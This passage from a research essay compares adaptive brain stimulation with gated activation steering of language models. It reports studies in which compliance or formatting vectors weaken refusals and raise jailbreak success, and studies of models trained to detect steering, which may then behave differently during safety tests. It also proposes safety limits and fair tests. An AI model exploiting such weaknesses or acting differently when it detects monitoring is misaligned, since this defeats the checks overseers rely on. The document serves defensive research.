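A simple instruction had a much larger effect. When the researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, it restarted in 31.7% of steered answers. Developers who combine steering with such instructions could therefore weaken the steering. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering for safety, where the steered answer may look sensible. A polite refusal, for instance, might trigger fewer restarts than a sudden digression about body positions.

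A gate could make recovery more likely. If it closes after a few steered sentences, the model continues unsteered with the steered text still in its context. This resembles the unsteered test, in which restarts were more common and nearly always worked. The gate might then have to reopen to keep its effect. This is an inference, and it applies mainly when the steered text conflicts with the user's request.

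This kind of recovery resembles tolerance because the effect fades while the dose stays the same. But the recovery lasts only as long as the conversation, and it does not become stronger when developers use the vector more often.

### Compensation in later layers

A model can also compensate without any visible correction. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) described the "Hydra effect", in which later layers partly make up for a layer that researchers have disabled. Suppose one layer adds 4 units of support for a word and a later layer adds 1. If researchers remove the first contribution, the total would fall from 5 to 1 if the later layer did not change. If the later layer instead adds 3, the total falls only to 3.

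Steering usually adds a vector and leaves every layer in place, so this result does not apply to it directly. The result is most relevant to methods that remove a direction from the activations. Finlayson and colleagues found a related effect, in which later layers tend to correct small disturbances.

This compensation happens within a single pass through the model, including the first steered pass. It weakens the effect of a given α but doesn't make that effect fade with repeated use. Developers who choose α by looking at the model's answers have already allowed for it. They could overestimate the effect if they looked only at activations just above the steered layer, before later layers had compensated.

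### Training with steering switched on

A model can adapt in a lasting way when developers change its weights. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied training data that makes a model more sycophantic, malicious or likely to invent facts. They developed preventative steering, which adds the vector for the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards.

It may seem odd to steer a model towards the trait one wants to avoid. Training changes the weights to make the model's output match the training data. If steering already supplies the trait, the weights need to change less in that direction. A simple example shows the idea, with invented numbers. Suppose the model starts with a trait level of 2 and the data push it towards 10:

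- Ordinary training has to raise the level by 8 through the weights, so the model ends at 10.
- If steering adds 6 during training, the weights have to add only 2. When the steering stops, the model is at 4.

The effects of real training do not add up this neatly, but the results followed the same pattern. After the researchers removed the steering, the models showed less of the unwanted trait than models trained on the same data without steering. Steering during training also preserved general ability better than steering against the trait afterward.

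The same reasoning suggests a danger in training a model while steering it away from a trait. In the example, if steering subtracts 6, the weights would have to add 14 before the output matched the data. The model would then show the trait at a level of 10 with steering and 16 without it. Steering would have lost its effect, and removing it would leave the model worse than if developers had never used it.

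This would be the closest counterpart to clinical tolerance, and the jump from 10 to 16 would resemble rebound tremor. It is an inference from a toy calculation, and it applies only if the training data favour the trait. Training on unrelated data would put little pressure on the weights to cancel the steering. With a gate, that pressure would come mainly from examples that open it, so the model might adapt in the situations where developers most want steering to work.

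### Models that detect steering

Training can also teach a model to report steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to say whether a concept vector had been added to their activations and to name the concept. On 121 concepts not used in training, the best model detected 95.5% of the vectors and correctly named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms on unsteered prompts. Before training, it had detected 7.9%.

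The models were good at detecting new vectors that pointed in similar directions to those in training, but they detected almost none that were very different. A model trained this way might therefore detect one steering method and miss another.

Learning to detect steering didn't help the models resist it. The researchers steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave those answers more often after the training than before. In Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because strong steering often made the original models write nonsense, which didn't count as the intended wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent.

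The training also had other effects that could explain the change. It lowered Gemma's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 73.9% to 51.1%. In Qwen 2.5 32B, it raised compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23% before any steering. The experiment shows that a model can learn to detect steering without becoming tolerant of it, but it doesn't show that detection itself makes steering more effective.

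Detection could still cause problems in safety tests, because a model that could tell when a gate had opened might behave differently at those moments. Fonseca Rivera and Africa warn evaluators not to assume that steering is invisible to a model. Models without special training rarely detected the vectors in their study, so the risk is greater if developers train a model on examples of steering.

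### Measuring adaptation in a steered model

Whenever developers retrain a model that they steer, they can use the on/off comparison from tremor research to check whether the steering still works as well. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of test prompts without steering and 5% with it, and after retraining the rate with steering rises to 15%. If the rate without steering has risen to 30%, steering still prevents 15 harmful answers per 100 prompts, but the model itself has become worse. If the rate without steering is still 20%, steering now prevents only five, so the vector has lost much of its effect.

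The comparison should be more reliable in models than in patients. A model with frozen weights does not rebound when developers switch steering off, and they can run both versions on the same prompts.

To test whether a model recovers from steering within an answer, developers should compare early and late parts of long answers while steering stays on. An average over the whole answer could hide a strong effect at the start and a weak one at the end.

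## Side effects of stimulation and of steering

A treatment can keep its intended effect for years and still cause harm elsewhere. Closed-loop control could reduce this harm by delivering less current when the patient needs less. A gate could similarly reduce the side effects of steering a model by steering less when less is needed.

### How stimulation causes side effects

Some side effects occur because current spreads beyond its target. The subthalamic nucleus is small, and only part of it controls movement. Other parts connect to brain networks for thinking. *Cognitive effects of adaptive deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Ferrucci, Ruggiero and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that current reaching these parts contributes to the cognitive problems some patients have after surgery. One hypothesis is that the current disrupts normal signals there, much as a small injury would.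 The paper also cites studies in which patients who received more energy had more cognitive and behavioural problems, though those patients may also have been sicker.

Current that stays on target can also do harm, because the target may serve several functions. Clinicians usually tune DBS for tremor, stiffness and slowness, and the best setting for these may be wrong for walking. Fleeting and colleagues report that freezing of gait, a sudden inability to step forward, persists or first appears in up to a third of patients after surgery on the subthalamic nucleus. They describe a device that detects walking and switches to a separate setting for it. In three people, the device improved both walking and the other symptoms.

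The same stimulation can have opposite effects in different people. Fleeting and colleagues describe an analysis of 61 Parkinson's patients and 46 Alzheimer's patients. In both diseases, a stronger connection between the electrodes and a memory circuit was associated with cognitive decline in patients under 65 and with improvement in older patients. In preliminary results, stimulating a depression circuit helped severely depressed patients but was linked to depression in people who had none before.

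A level of stimulation that is right at one time can also be too high at another. In Cleveland Clinic's *Trial*, an article about ADAPT-PD, the movement specialist Michal Gostkowski calls a continuous setting "a best guess". When medication is already controlling the symptoms, the same current can cause involuntary movement. This is the side effect that adaptive DBS should be best able to prevent.

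### Speech, movement, mood and thinking

Early tests of adaptive stimulation were encouraging. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease demonstrates reduced speech side effects* (Little, Tripoliti and colleagues, 2016) found fewer speech problems with adaptive than with continuous stimulation in short sessions. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation controls levodopa‐induced side effects in Parkinsonian patients* (Rosa, Arlotti and colleagues, 2017) reported that adaptive stimulation controlled side effects of levodopa, the main Parkinson's drug.

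ADAPT-PD found little change in speech. According to the FDA, average scores on a questionnaire about voice problems changed by less than one point in both adaptive modes, although some patients' scores changed by more than 40. There may have been little to improve, since the participants' symptoms were already well controlled. The current also stayed fairly high, with an average lower limit of 2.1 milliamps and an average upper limit of about 3, so any speech problem that 2 milliamps could cause would have remained.

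Involuntary movement also changed little. On continuous stimulation, patients recorded troublesome involuntary movement for less than an hour a day. That time fell by 0.3 hours in single-threshold mode and 0.1 hours in dual-threshold mode, each with a standard error of 0.2 hours. A clinical score that covers involuntary movement and wearing-off of medication improved by 1.2 points in dual-threshold mode (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 2.4), but the score was one of many measures, so chance could explain the improvement.

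The trial provides little evidence about mood. It recorded one report of apathy and one of depressed mood on adaptive stimulation, but it had excluded people with more severe symptoms of depression.

The main evidence on how adaptive stimulation affects thinking comes from a study by Ferrucci and colleagues of 16 patients less than a week after surgery. In one day, the patients took tests of reaction time, word fluency, naming and recognition memory once before stimulation and four times during eight hours of adaptive stimulation. No score changed significantly. Four patients took the same tests with continuous stimulation, and their reaction times did change. The average rose from 419 milliseconds before stimulation to 636 at the third test, then fell to 399 at the fourth.

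These results don't show that adaptive stimulation is better for thinking. One slow patient can greatly shift an average of only four patients, and times at the third test ranged from 325 to 1,163 milliseconds. The average with adaptive stimulation followed a similar but smaller pattern, from 467 to 521 and then 449 milliseconds. Ferrucci and colleagues did not compare the two treatments directly because so few patients had continuous stimulation. Eight hours is also too short to reveal a gradual decline, and swelling after surgery may have affected the scores. The paper's listed affiliations include Newronika, which makes an adaptive implant.

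### Adverse events in ADAPT-PD

The FDA's review counts stimulation-related adverse events in all 85 participants, including the 17 with the newer type of stimulation. The estimates in the last column adjust for the different lengths of the phases.

| Phase | Approximate length | Participants with an event | Events | Events per 100 patient-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous stimulation | 1 month | 4 of 85 | 4 | 5 |
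| Adaptive, setup and adjustment | Up to 2 months | 39 of 70 | 75 | At least 54 |
| Adaptive, evaluation | 1 or 2 months | 17 of 60 | 23 | 22 |
| Adaptive, long-term follow-up | 10 months | 17 of 59 | 24 | 4 |

Side effects were most frequent while clinicians were adjusting the settings, and in the long run they were about as rare as on continuous stimulation. So most of the extra side effects seem to come from finding the settings rather than from adaptive control itself. But the comparison is biased in both directions. Participants had joined the trial because they were stable on continuous stimulation, which makes its side effects look rarer than they are. The long-term rate on adaptive stimulation also looks too low, because some participants who did badly on it left before that phase.

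The most common adverse events during setup were involuntary movement, in 16 of the 70 participants, and worsening of Parkinson's symptoms, in 13. One would expect too much current to cause the involuntary movement and too little to worsen the symptoms. Many of the events were mild, because the trial counted any complaint that led to reprogramming as an adverse event. About 95% had resolved by the time of the FDA's analysis.

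*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* reports no serious device-related events through long-term follow-up. The FDA's review also covers the optional phase that followed, when one participant had a fall and a spinal fracture that counted as serious device events. Falls were common throughout, affecting 40% of participants. The investigators judged 93% of the falls unrelated to the treatment or the study, but that judgement is hard to check without a group on continuous stimulation over the same period.

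Medtronic's *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*, the device maker's summary of the trial, reports side effects separately for the two modes in the main group of patients. During the evaluation phase, 8 of 35 patients (23%) had a stimulation-related event in single-threshold mode and 5 of 40 (13%) in dual-threshold mode. The slower dual-threshold mode may cause fewer side effects, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

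### What changing the current adds

Patients can feel changes in the current. *Deep brain stimulation in post‐traumatic dystonia* describes five patients with involuntary muscle contractions after a head injury, all of whom had tingling when clinicians reset their stimulation. An adaptive device may change the current many times a day. Three participants in ADAPT-PD reported tingling during setup, so tingling seems uncommon when the changes are small.

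Slower changes in stimulation probably help prevent such sensations. The default rise time in single-threshold mode is the shortest the device allows, and clinicians chose a slower rise for about a third of the electrodes. The FDA doesn't give their reasons, but preventing these sensations may have been one.

Adaptive control can also use more battery power. Single-threshold mode shortened estimated battery life by a median of 4% a year compared with continuous stimulation, while dual-threshold mode lengthened it by 5%. If the device can't be recharged, shorter battery life means earlier replacement surgery.

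### Preferring the treatment with less good time

At the end of each month in ADAPT-PD, patients compared their last 14 days with their earlier continuous stimulation. In single-threshold mode, 22 of 33 preferred adaptive stimulation and 7 preferred continuous. In dual-threshold mode, 28 of 40 preferred adaptive and 4 preferred continuous. Medtronic's figure of 98% is the share who stayed on adaptive stimulation after the evaluation phase, and going back to continuous stimulation would have meant leaving the study.

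Many of these patients had less good time in their diaries than before. Koeglsperger and colleagues give a figure of 45% for this group, but it is unclear which total they used. Across both modes, 29 of 64 recorded results (also 45%) showed less good time, so if the figure covered all patients, nearly everyone who lost good time would have had to prefer adaptive stimulation anyway. It may instead cover only those who chose an adaptive mode, because Koeglsperger and colleagues add that patients were nearly as likely to choose a mode with worse diary results as one with better results.

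The patients' preferences suggest that they valued things the diary doesn't measure, such as steadier symptoms, fewer side effects at certain times of day, or a greater sense of control. For example, 12 predictable good hours a day may well be easier to live with than 13 that come and go without warning. In Medtronic's summary, 66% of patients named help with fluctuations as a reason for their preference, and 45% named side effects.

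Expectation and noise in the short diaries could also explain some of the mismatch. The trial's wrist-worn sensors might have shown whether they did, but the sensor scores did not correlate with the standard measures.

Expectation can't explain which of the two adaptive modes patients preferred, because they didn't know which was which. Dual-threshold mode had better diary results on average, but only 11 patients preferred it, while 10 preferred single-threshold mode and 6 had no preference. This suggests that the diary didn't record everything that affected patients' preferences, or that the differences it recorded were too small for patients to notice.

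People's ratings of a steered model could differ from its test scores in the same way, and sometimes the ratings would be right. But users may also prefer a model because it flatters them, so their preference alone isn't evidence that steering has improved the answers.

### What steering can damage

Steering can make a model's text less fluent and its answers less accurate, as happened when Nguyen and Vu steered Gemma 2 away from toxic text. Some methods do less damage. Activation capping, for example, left scores on four benchmarks intact.

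Steering towards refusal can make a model reject harmless requests, as Lee and colleagues warned. Models sometimes do this even without steering, so a developer might steer them away from refusal to make them more helpful. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects safety.

They built one vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusing and a complying reply, to make models more compliant. A second vector came from requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a standard data format. Both vectors did their job in the three models tested:

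| Model | Harmless requests refused, before and after compliance steering | Valid JSON answers, before and after JSON steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9%, 6% | 61%, 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2%, 0% | 63%, 69% |
| Gemma 7B | 18%, 1% | 69%, 81% |

The researchers then sent the models 400 harmful requests. The steered models complied more often than the originals, and the increase was larger when automated jailbreaks rewrote the requests. In some cases, the jailbreaks succeeded nearly 99% of the time, but that rate includes the effect of the jailbreak itself, so it overstates what steering added. The simulated attackers could neither see nor change the steering, so the weakness came from a developer's ordinary attempt to improve the product.

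Xiong and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to the first few words of an answer. Safety training relies heavily on the model opening with a refusal. Steering towards compliance makes that opening less likely, and an answer that begins helpfully tends to continue that way. A JSON vector can have a similar effect because an answer that opens with a data structure doesn't open with a refusal. They found that steering changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens and moved the activations for harmful requests closer to those for harmless ones.

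The JSON vector is a useful case for closed-loop steering because its strength was not fixed. At each token, the researchers measured how far the activations were from their usual position for JSON requests and added the difference:

h becomes h + (z − ⟨h, u⟩) u

Here u is the JSON direction scaled to length 1, and z is the average position along it for JSON requests. If z is 5 and the current position is 3, the method adds 2 units. This method is a minor loop, like closed-loop spinal cord stimulation. It still weakened safety, because controlling the dose precisely doesn't help much when the direction itself has side effects.

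### Overlap with refusal

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested whether a vector's direction predicts this harm. They steered six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. The vectors were for traits such as sycophancy and openness, and none was meant to affect refusals.

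Steering alone usually changed this rate by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreaks added, steering raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. In one of the worst cases, a vector for self-awareness raised the rate in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 4% to 42% without a jailbreak, and the rate reached 80% with one.

A trait's name did not reliably predict how steering toward it would affect safety. Steering toward sycophancy generally made models less safe, as one might expect, but steering toward coordination with other AI systems made them safer. A much better predictor was the angle between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Models became easier to misuse when the vector pointed against the refusal direction and harder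 to misuse when it pointed along it.

In five of the six models, this angle explained at least 85% of the variation in the effect under one type of jailbreak, but in the smallest model it explained almost none. The link also looked stronger in larger models. Compared with a vector at right angles to refusal, one with a cosine of −0.1 would raise the success rate by about 19 points per unit of steering strength in the largest Qwen model, but by only about 4 in Llama 2. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive. Part of the difference might instead come from vector length, which the cosine ignores, because a longer vector moves the activations further.

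They tested the explanation by removing the part of each vector that lies along the refusal direction r, scaled to length 1:

v becomes v − ⟨v, r⟩ r

If ⟨v, r⟩ is −2, the formula adds 2 units of r, which leaves the vector at right angles to the refusal direction. Removing this overlap consistently reduced the effect on safety, so the overlap is probably a cause of the harm as well as a sign of it. Developers can also use this correction as a partial remedy without a gate.

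The two studies support each other, since a vector that makes later layers process harmful requests as harmless should also point away from refusal. But the models tested date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards. The mechanism may well exist in newer models, though the effect could be much larger or smaller.

### What a gate can prevent

Neither study tested a gate. Xiong and colleagues built their compliance vector using CAST's method but applied the vector to every request.

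While the gate is closed, the model runs as it would without steering, so side effects can come only from earlier steered tokens. When the gate is open, steering has the same side effects as always-on steering with the same vector and strength. The average harm therefore depends on how often the gate opens on inputs where the vector is harmful.

Suppose a compliance vector raises the share of harmful requests that succeed from 5% to 40%, and a gate is meant to open only on harmless requests. If the gate wrongly opens on a random 10% of harmful requests, the share rises to 8.5%. But its mistakes are unlikely to be random. A harmful request that looks harmless is more likely both to open the gate and to get past the model's own refusal, so steering would do the most harm on requests the model is already least likely to refuse.

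A gate helps even less if its condition is unrelated to the side effect. A gate for the JSON vector would open whenever a user asks for JSON, whether or not the request is harmful. It would prevent the side effect on all other requests, but the model would still be fully steered when responding to a harmful request for JSON.

An adaptive stimulator has the same limit. When the current is high, it spreads at least as far as the same current would under continuous stimulation. In ADAPT-PD, stimulation also never switched off completely, so the device could reduce side effects only as much as a lower dose would. Clinicians have to change where the current goes to reduce side effects during stimulation itself. Fleeting and colleagues report that directing it at the centre of the subthalamic nucleus improved balance and the first steps of walking more than conventional stimulation did. Removing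 the refusal component from a steering vector is a similar change.

### Distance in the brain, angle in a model

Current spreads outward from an electrode and mostly affects nearby tissue. A steering vector changes nearly every number in the residual stream, and its effect on a later neuron depends on the angle between the vector and the neuron's input weights w, not on distance. Here "neuron" means a unit inside a layer, as is usual in interpretability research, not an entry in the residual stream as in GAPS.

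If the layer takes the steered activations directly as input, adding αv changes the neuron's input by α⟨w, v⟩, which is zero only if w and v are orthogonal. In a 2,560-dimensional residual stream, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02. With w of length 1 and αv of length 50, an unrelated neuron's input would typically shift by about 1. Each of these shifts may be harmless, but steering produces thousands of them.

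The side effects of steering depend partly on what single neurons do. If a neuron mixes unrelated concepts, pushing it for a wanted concept would also push an unwanted one. Recent findings suggest that this mixing is less common than researchers have generally thought, which was that most neurons do it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, Goodfire, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model each have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

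If so, many side effects of steering may come from pushing too many neurons rather than from neurons with mixed roles. Developers could then reduce these side effects by steering only the relevant neurons. A surgeon can't do this with an electrode, which stimulates whatever cells are nearby. GAPS also steers selectively, but it selects entries in the residual stream rather than neurons, so its results don't directly test this idea.

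A neuron might promote one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Lowering the activation from 3 to 0 would remove the first concept, but lowering it to −3 could introduce the second. Developers who steer single neurons might avoid this by stopping at zero.

Steering would still have side effects even if each neuron served only one concept. If a model uses the same neurons for willingness to help with a recipe and with a crime, those neurons serve the single concept of willingness to help, and steering them changes both answers. The memory circuit that Fleeting and colleagues describe poses a similar problem, because targeting it accurately doesn't guarantee a good effect.

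### Which side effects carry over

Brain stimulation and model steering can both have off-target effects, for the same reasons. The intervention reaches more than its target, the target serves more than one purpose, and a dose that suits one moment can be too strong for another. The two steering studies provide direct evidence of these effects in models, so this conclusion doesn't depend on the clinical analogy.

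Side effects that depend on tissue do not apply to AI models. A model can't have tingling, slurred speech or swelling after surgery, and the rates of these problems in ADAPT-PD are not evidence of how often steering will go wrong.

People also discover the side effects of stimulation and steering in different ways. Patients in ADAPT-PD felt many of their side effects and reported them, so clinicians could change the settings. A developer who adds a steering vector for JSON output and checks the format of the answers will see only an improvement. The loss of safety appears when someone sends a harmful request, and that person has no reason to report it.

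## Safety limits, fallback modes and fair tests

People who misuse a steered model won't report its failures, so developers need other ways to notice when a gate has failed. Makers of closed-loop medical devices plan for failure by limiting what the device can do, recording what it does, and choosing a safe setting for when its signal can't be trusted.

### What regulators ask of a closed loop

The main US recommendations are in the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). They cover closed-loop devices in general, including insulin pumps and ventilators. They are not legally binding, and the FDA notes that implanted neurostimulators may need further precautions because of their long-term use. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider several safety features:

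- **Bounds** on the amount of treatment, its total over time and how fast it changes. The total includes treatment the body has not yet responded to.
- **Entry conditions**, so that automatic control starts only when the device has enough information about the patient.
- **Exit conditions**, with a clear account of the patient's state for whoever takes over.
- **Alerts**, for example when the output has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target.
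- **Fallback modes** for faults the device can detect.

The FDA also recommends following IEC 60601-1-10, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for closed-loop controllers, or an equivalent method. The standard, *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), applies to many kinds of controllers, including neural networks. To comply, a device must be able to log at least its target, its output, the signal it measures and any other patient measurement it uses. The manufacturer chooses the log's detail and length but must base them on the hazards.

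Automation also changes how people behave. The FDA warns of complacency, in which users check a device less because they trust it, and automation bias, in which they believe its output without verifying it. Users may also lose track of the patient's condition or forget how to make the decisions themselves.

A closed loop can hide a problem by compensating for it. If a patient's blood pressure keeps falling and a device keeps giving more of a drug to raise it, the pressure may look normal and no alarm will sound. The FDA therefore recommends showing users the current and past dose as well as the controlled measurement.

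A gate could hide a problem in the same way. If an update makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests and the gate responds by steering more, harmful answers might stay rare, and a developer who looked only at the answers would miss the change. This is an inference, but it depends only on the loop compensating, which can happen in a model as well as in a body.

### Safeguards in implants

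The RNS epilepsy implant limits stimulation in several ways. According to NeuroPace's *RNS System Programming Manual* (2026), clinicians can program up to five therapies for each detected event. Each therapy has one or two bursts of pulses, so one event can trigger at most ten bursts. Marks and colleagues write that if the abnormal activity continues after the last therapy, the device stops stimulating until the detector has reset and found a new event. Clinicians also set a maximum number of events the device will treat per day.

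Patients can suspend stimulation by holding a magnet over the implant, and it can resume when they take the magnet away. This feature is on by default, but clinicians can disable it. The programming software also blocks combinations of current and pulse length that would put too much charge through an electrode, since a current that is safe with short pulses may be unsafe with long ones.

The three types of implant respond differently to faults:

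| Implant | Fault | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| RNS | Low battery, serious internal error or interference from surgical equipment | No detection or stimulation |
| Adaptive DBS | Interference that makes the brain signal unusable | Continuous stimulation |
| Closed-loop SCS | Noise that makes the nerve response unreliable | Fixed current |

These choices probably reflect what happens when stimulation stops. The benefit of RNS builds up over months, so a short pause may do little harm, whereas Parkinson's symptoms can return soon after DBS stops. Continuous DBS is also a treatment in itself, and far more evidence supports it than adaptive DBS.

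A fallback mode also needs a way back to automatic control. For spinal implants, Marks and colleagues describe "trust checks", which test whether the system is still working as its designers assumed. For instance, the size of a nerve response can't be negative, so a negative measurement should reduce trust in the signal. Designers must decide how long the checks have to pass before automatic control resumes, and which target the device should then use.

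### A proposal for gated steering

The rules below are a proposal that adapts these medical safeguards to language models. The numbers are only examples.

NeuroPace advises clinicians to simulate detection on a patient's stored recordings, and to enable stimulation only once the device is detecting the right activity. Developers could likewise record when a gate would have opened in real conversations before letting it change the model's activations.

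Steering should have a **maximum strength** that limits the total change in the activations, since α is only one part of the dose. With a vector of length 10, α = 2 moves the activations by 20 units at one layer, and could add as much as 160 units in total if applied at eight layers. If a model has two gates, the limit should cover their combined effect, which could be too strong even if each gate stayed within its own limit.

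**A gate should steer only a limited number of tokens in each response**, for example 200. If the unwanted state persists after that, more of the same steering may not help. When the gate reaches the limit, it should end the answer or pass it to another system, and alert the developer. If it only stopped steering, as RNS stops stimulating, the model could finish a harmful answer. For a gate designed to steer whole answers, a daily limit on the number of steered answers would make more sense.

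**The system should log every firing.** In gated steering, the IEC's list corresponds directly to the threshold, the steering strength, the probe's score and any other input to the gate. Storing four 4-byte numbers for each token of a 500-token answer takes 8,000 bytes, so a million such answers would need about 8 gigabytes. The log should also record the model version and every switch to or from the fallback.

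The FDA recommends that manufacturers track changes to components made by other companies and test whether the device still meets its specifications. A gated steering system needs similar checks after each model update. Rescoring stored prompts shows whether the gate's threshold still works. Developers also need to test the steering vector, because an update may change its effect even if the probe still detects the right state.

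Developers could allow the gate to run only for model versions that have passed these checks, and only in languages and at prompt lengths they have tested. The system would switch to its fallback if a score was missing or far outside the tested range, or if the gate opened at an unusual rate. The gate would resume only after passing its checks again.

Safety limits should not depend on the gate working properly. Marks and colleagues recommend that designers of AI-based implants keep safety limits and fallback modes separate from the AI, so that they can update the AI without weakening the safeguards. In a steered model, separate code could enforce the maximum steering strength regardless of the probe's output.

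Reviewers also have to read the alerts, and they may stop taking them seriously if only 9% are correct. Developers could occasionally add known harmful prompts to the review queue and measure how many the reviewers catch.

### Choosing a fallback

The best fallback depends on what happens to harmful and harmless requests while the gate is out of use. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 requests arrive in that time, 100 of them harmful. Without steering, the model complies with 20% of harmful requests. Weak constant steering cuts that to 10% but spoils 1% of harmless answers. A second system, such as another model that screens requests, blocks 90% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones, and passes the rest to the unsteered model.

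| Fallback | Harmful answers | Harmless requests spoiled | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20 | 0 | Relies entirely on the model's own safety training |
| Weak constant steering | 10 | 999 | Side effects on every request, perhaps with little protection |
| Another system | 2 | 500 | May be slow, overloaded or subject to the same fault |

Turning steering off is a reasonable fallback if the unsteered model is already acceptable and the gate improves it only modestly. Passing requests to another system makes more sense when a single harmful answer could do serious damage. That system should not use the same probe, or it may fail on the same requests. It also needs enough capacity, because a faulty gate could send it all the traffic at once.

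Weak constant steering is the hardest fallback to justify without tests, though it looks like a safe compromise. It may have almost no effect if later layers correct for it, and if an update has changed what the steering vector does, the fault would affect every answer. The closest counterpart to continuous deep brain stimulation is always-on steering at a strength that developers have tested thoroughly on the current model.

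A fallback mode can't help with a fault that nobody detects. If a gate sticks open, it steers everything at full strength, but the strength limit caps the damage. No limit on steering helps when a gate sticks closed and leaves the model unsteered. Developers would notice a closed gate only through test prompts, an unusually low rate of openings or more harmful answers.

### A test with five arms

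Safeguards can make a gate less dangerous, but they don't show that it is better than simpler steering. A fair test, also offered here as a proposal, would run the same prompts under five conditions, or arms:

1. No steering.
2. Always-on steering at its best setting, tuned with as much effort as the gate.
3. Always-on steering at a matched dose, with the gate's total dose spread evenly over all tokens.
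4. A yoked gate, which delivers the same amount of steering as the real gate at times unrelated to the model's state.
5. The real gate.

The developers would tune each method on one set of prompts and test it on another. The last three arms would use the same vector and layers, so they differ only in how they distribute the steering.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Real gate and no steering | Does gated steering work at all? |
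| Real gate and best always-on steering | Is the gate better than the best simple alternative? |
| Real gate and yoked gate | Does it matter when the model is steered? |
| Yoked gate and matched always-on steering | Does it matter whether the dose is concentrated on fewer tokens? |
| Matched and best always-on steering | How much does the change in dose and settings matter? |

The real gate could beat matched always-on steering because of its timing or because it concentrates the dose. The yoked gate separates these explanations, much as random bursts did in the trial by Little and colleagues. If the yoked gate works as well as the real one, the probe's choice of moments adds no benefit.

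Matching the dose of gated and always-on steering requires a definition of dose. If the gate steers 20 of 200 tokens at a strength of 5, the strengths add up to 100, and always-on steering with the same total would use 0.5 per token. But electrical energy depends on the square of the current. If developers squared the steering strength in the same way, the gate's total would be 20 × 5² = 500, and always-on steering would need a strength of about 1.6 per token. Neither definition is clearly right for a model, so testing both would be best.

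Developers can build a yoked gate by recording when the real gate opens on each prompt and replaying that pattern on another prompt chosen at random. The replay steers the same number of tokens, at the same positions and strength. Position matters because the first few words of an answer often determine whether a model refuses. If the new answer is shorter than the recorded pattern, some of the steering is lost, so developers should report how much steering each arm received.

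A second yoked gate could help test whether the real gate succeeds by choosing the right prompts or the right tokens, which replaying patterns on other prompts doesn't show. It would steer the same prompts as the real gate, but at random tokens within each answer. If it did as well, choosing the prompts would be enough, and a simpler gate that checks only the prompt might work. If it did worse, that could be because it steered fewer of the opening words, so the two controls are most informative together.

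### Outcomes and excluded cases

Before seeing any results, developers should choose the outcomes, the number of prompts, and who or what will score the answers. One main outcome could be the share of harmful requests that the model helps with. A second could be the share of harmless requests it answers well, with a fixed limit on how far that share may fall, such as one percentage point. The scorers should not know which arm of the test an answer came from.

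Changing a trial's outcome criterion later makes the results harder to interpret, as happened in ADAPT-PD, and the confusion can persist. Koeglsperger and colleagues describe the trial's revised criterion as a loss of at most one standard deviation, but that was the original criterion.

Leaving out difficult cases can reverse a result. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 harmful prompts, counts each one the model helps with as a failure, and excludes 100 from the gated model's results because the probe gave no usable score. The gated model fails on 18 of the remaining 900 (2%), while always-on steering fails on 40 of all 1,000 (4%), so gating appears to halve the failure rate. But if the gated model also fails on 30 of the excluded prompts, it fails on 48 of 1,000 (4.8%), and always-on steering is better.

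The main analysis should include every prompt and treat the fallback as part of the gated system. Developers can separately report how the gate performs when its signal works. They should also count answers lost to crashes, time limits or broken text, and give the reason for each exclusion.

Clinical studies show why these counts matter. According to Marks and colleagues, the 82% reduction in seizures in the post-approval RNS study comes from 255 of the 324 patients who received an implant. The other 69 might have done better or worse, and readers can judge that uncertainty only because the study reported both numbers.

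A result also applies only to the settings people used. NeuroPace lists an option that adapts the stimulation frequency to the brain signal, but only 2% of patients in the main RNS trial used it, so the trial provides almost no evidence about it. Similarly, testing a gate that checks prompts would provide little evidence about a version that checks every token.

### What repeated runs can settle

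Unlike clinical researchers, developers can repeat a run with the same prompt and random numbers and change only the steering. Suppose the number of harmful answers falls from 50 to 30 when a gate replaces always-on steering. Comparing the answers to each prompt might show that 25 harmful answers became harmless and 5 harmless ones became harmful, and developers could then study those 5.

The software and hardware must also stay the same, because small rounding differences can change a token and then everything after it. When the model picks words at random, one pair of runs may be unrepresentative, so each prompt needs several runs.

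More runs can't make up for too few prompts. For an average over n prompts with k runs each, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the random error, is:

standard error = √(B/n + W/(nk))

Suppose a model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, with a variance of 0.04 between prompts (B) and 0.12 between runs of the same prompt (W). Running 100 prompts ten times each gives a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. Running 1,000 prompts once each takes the same number of runs but reduces the error to 1.3 points. Repeating the same 100 prompts indefinitely would still leave an error of 2 points, and it wouldn't correct for prompts that differ from what real users write.

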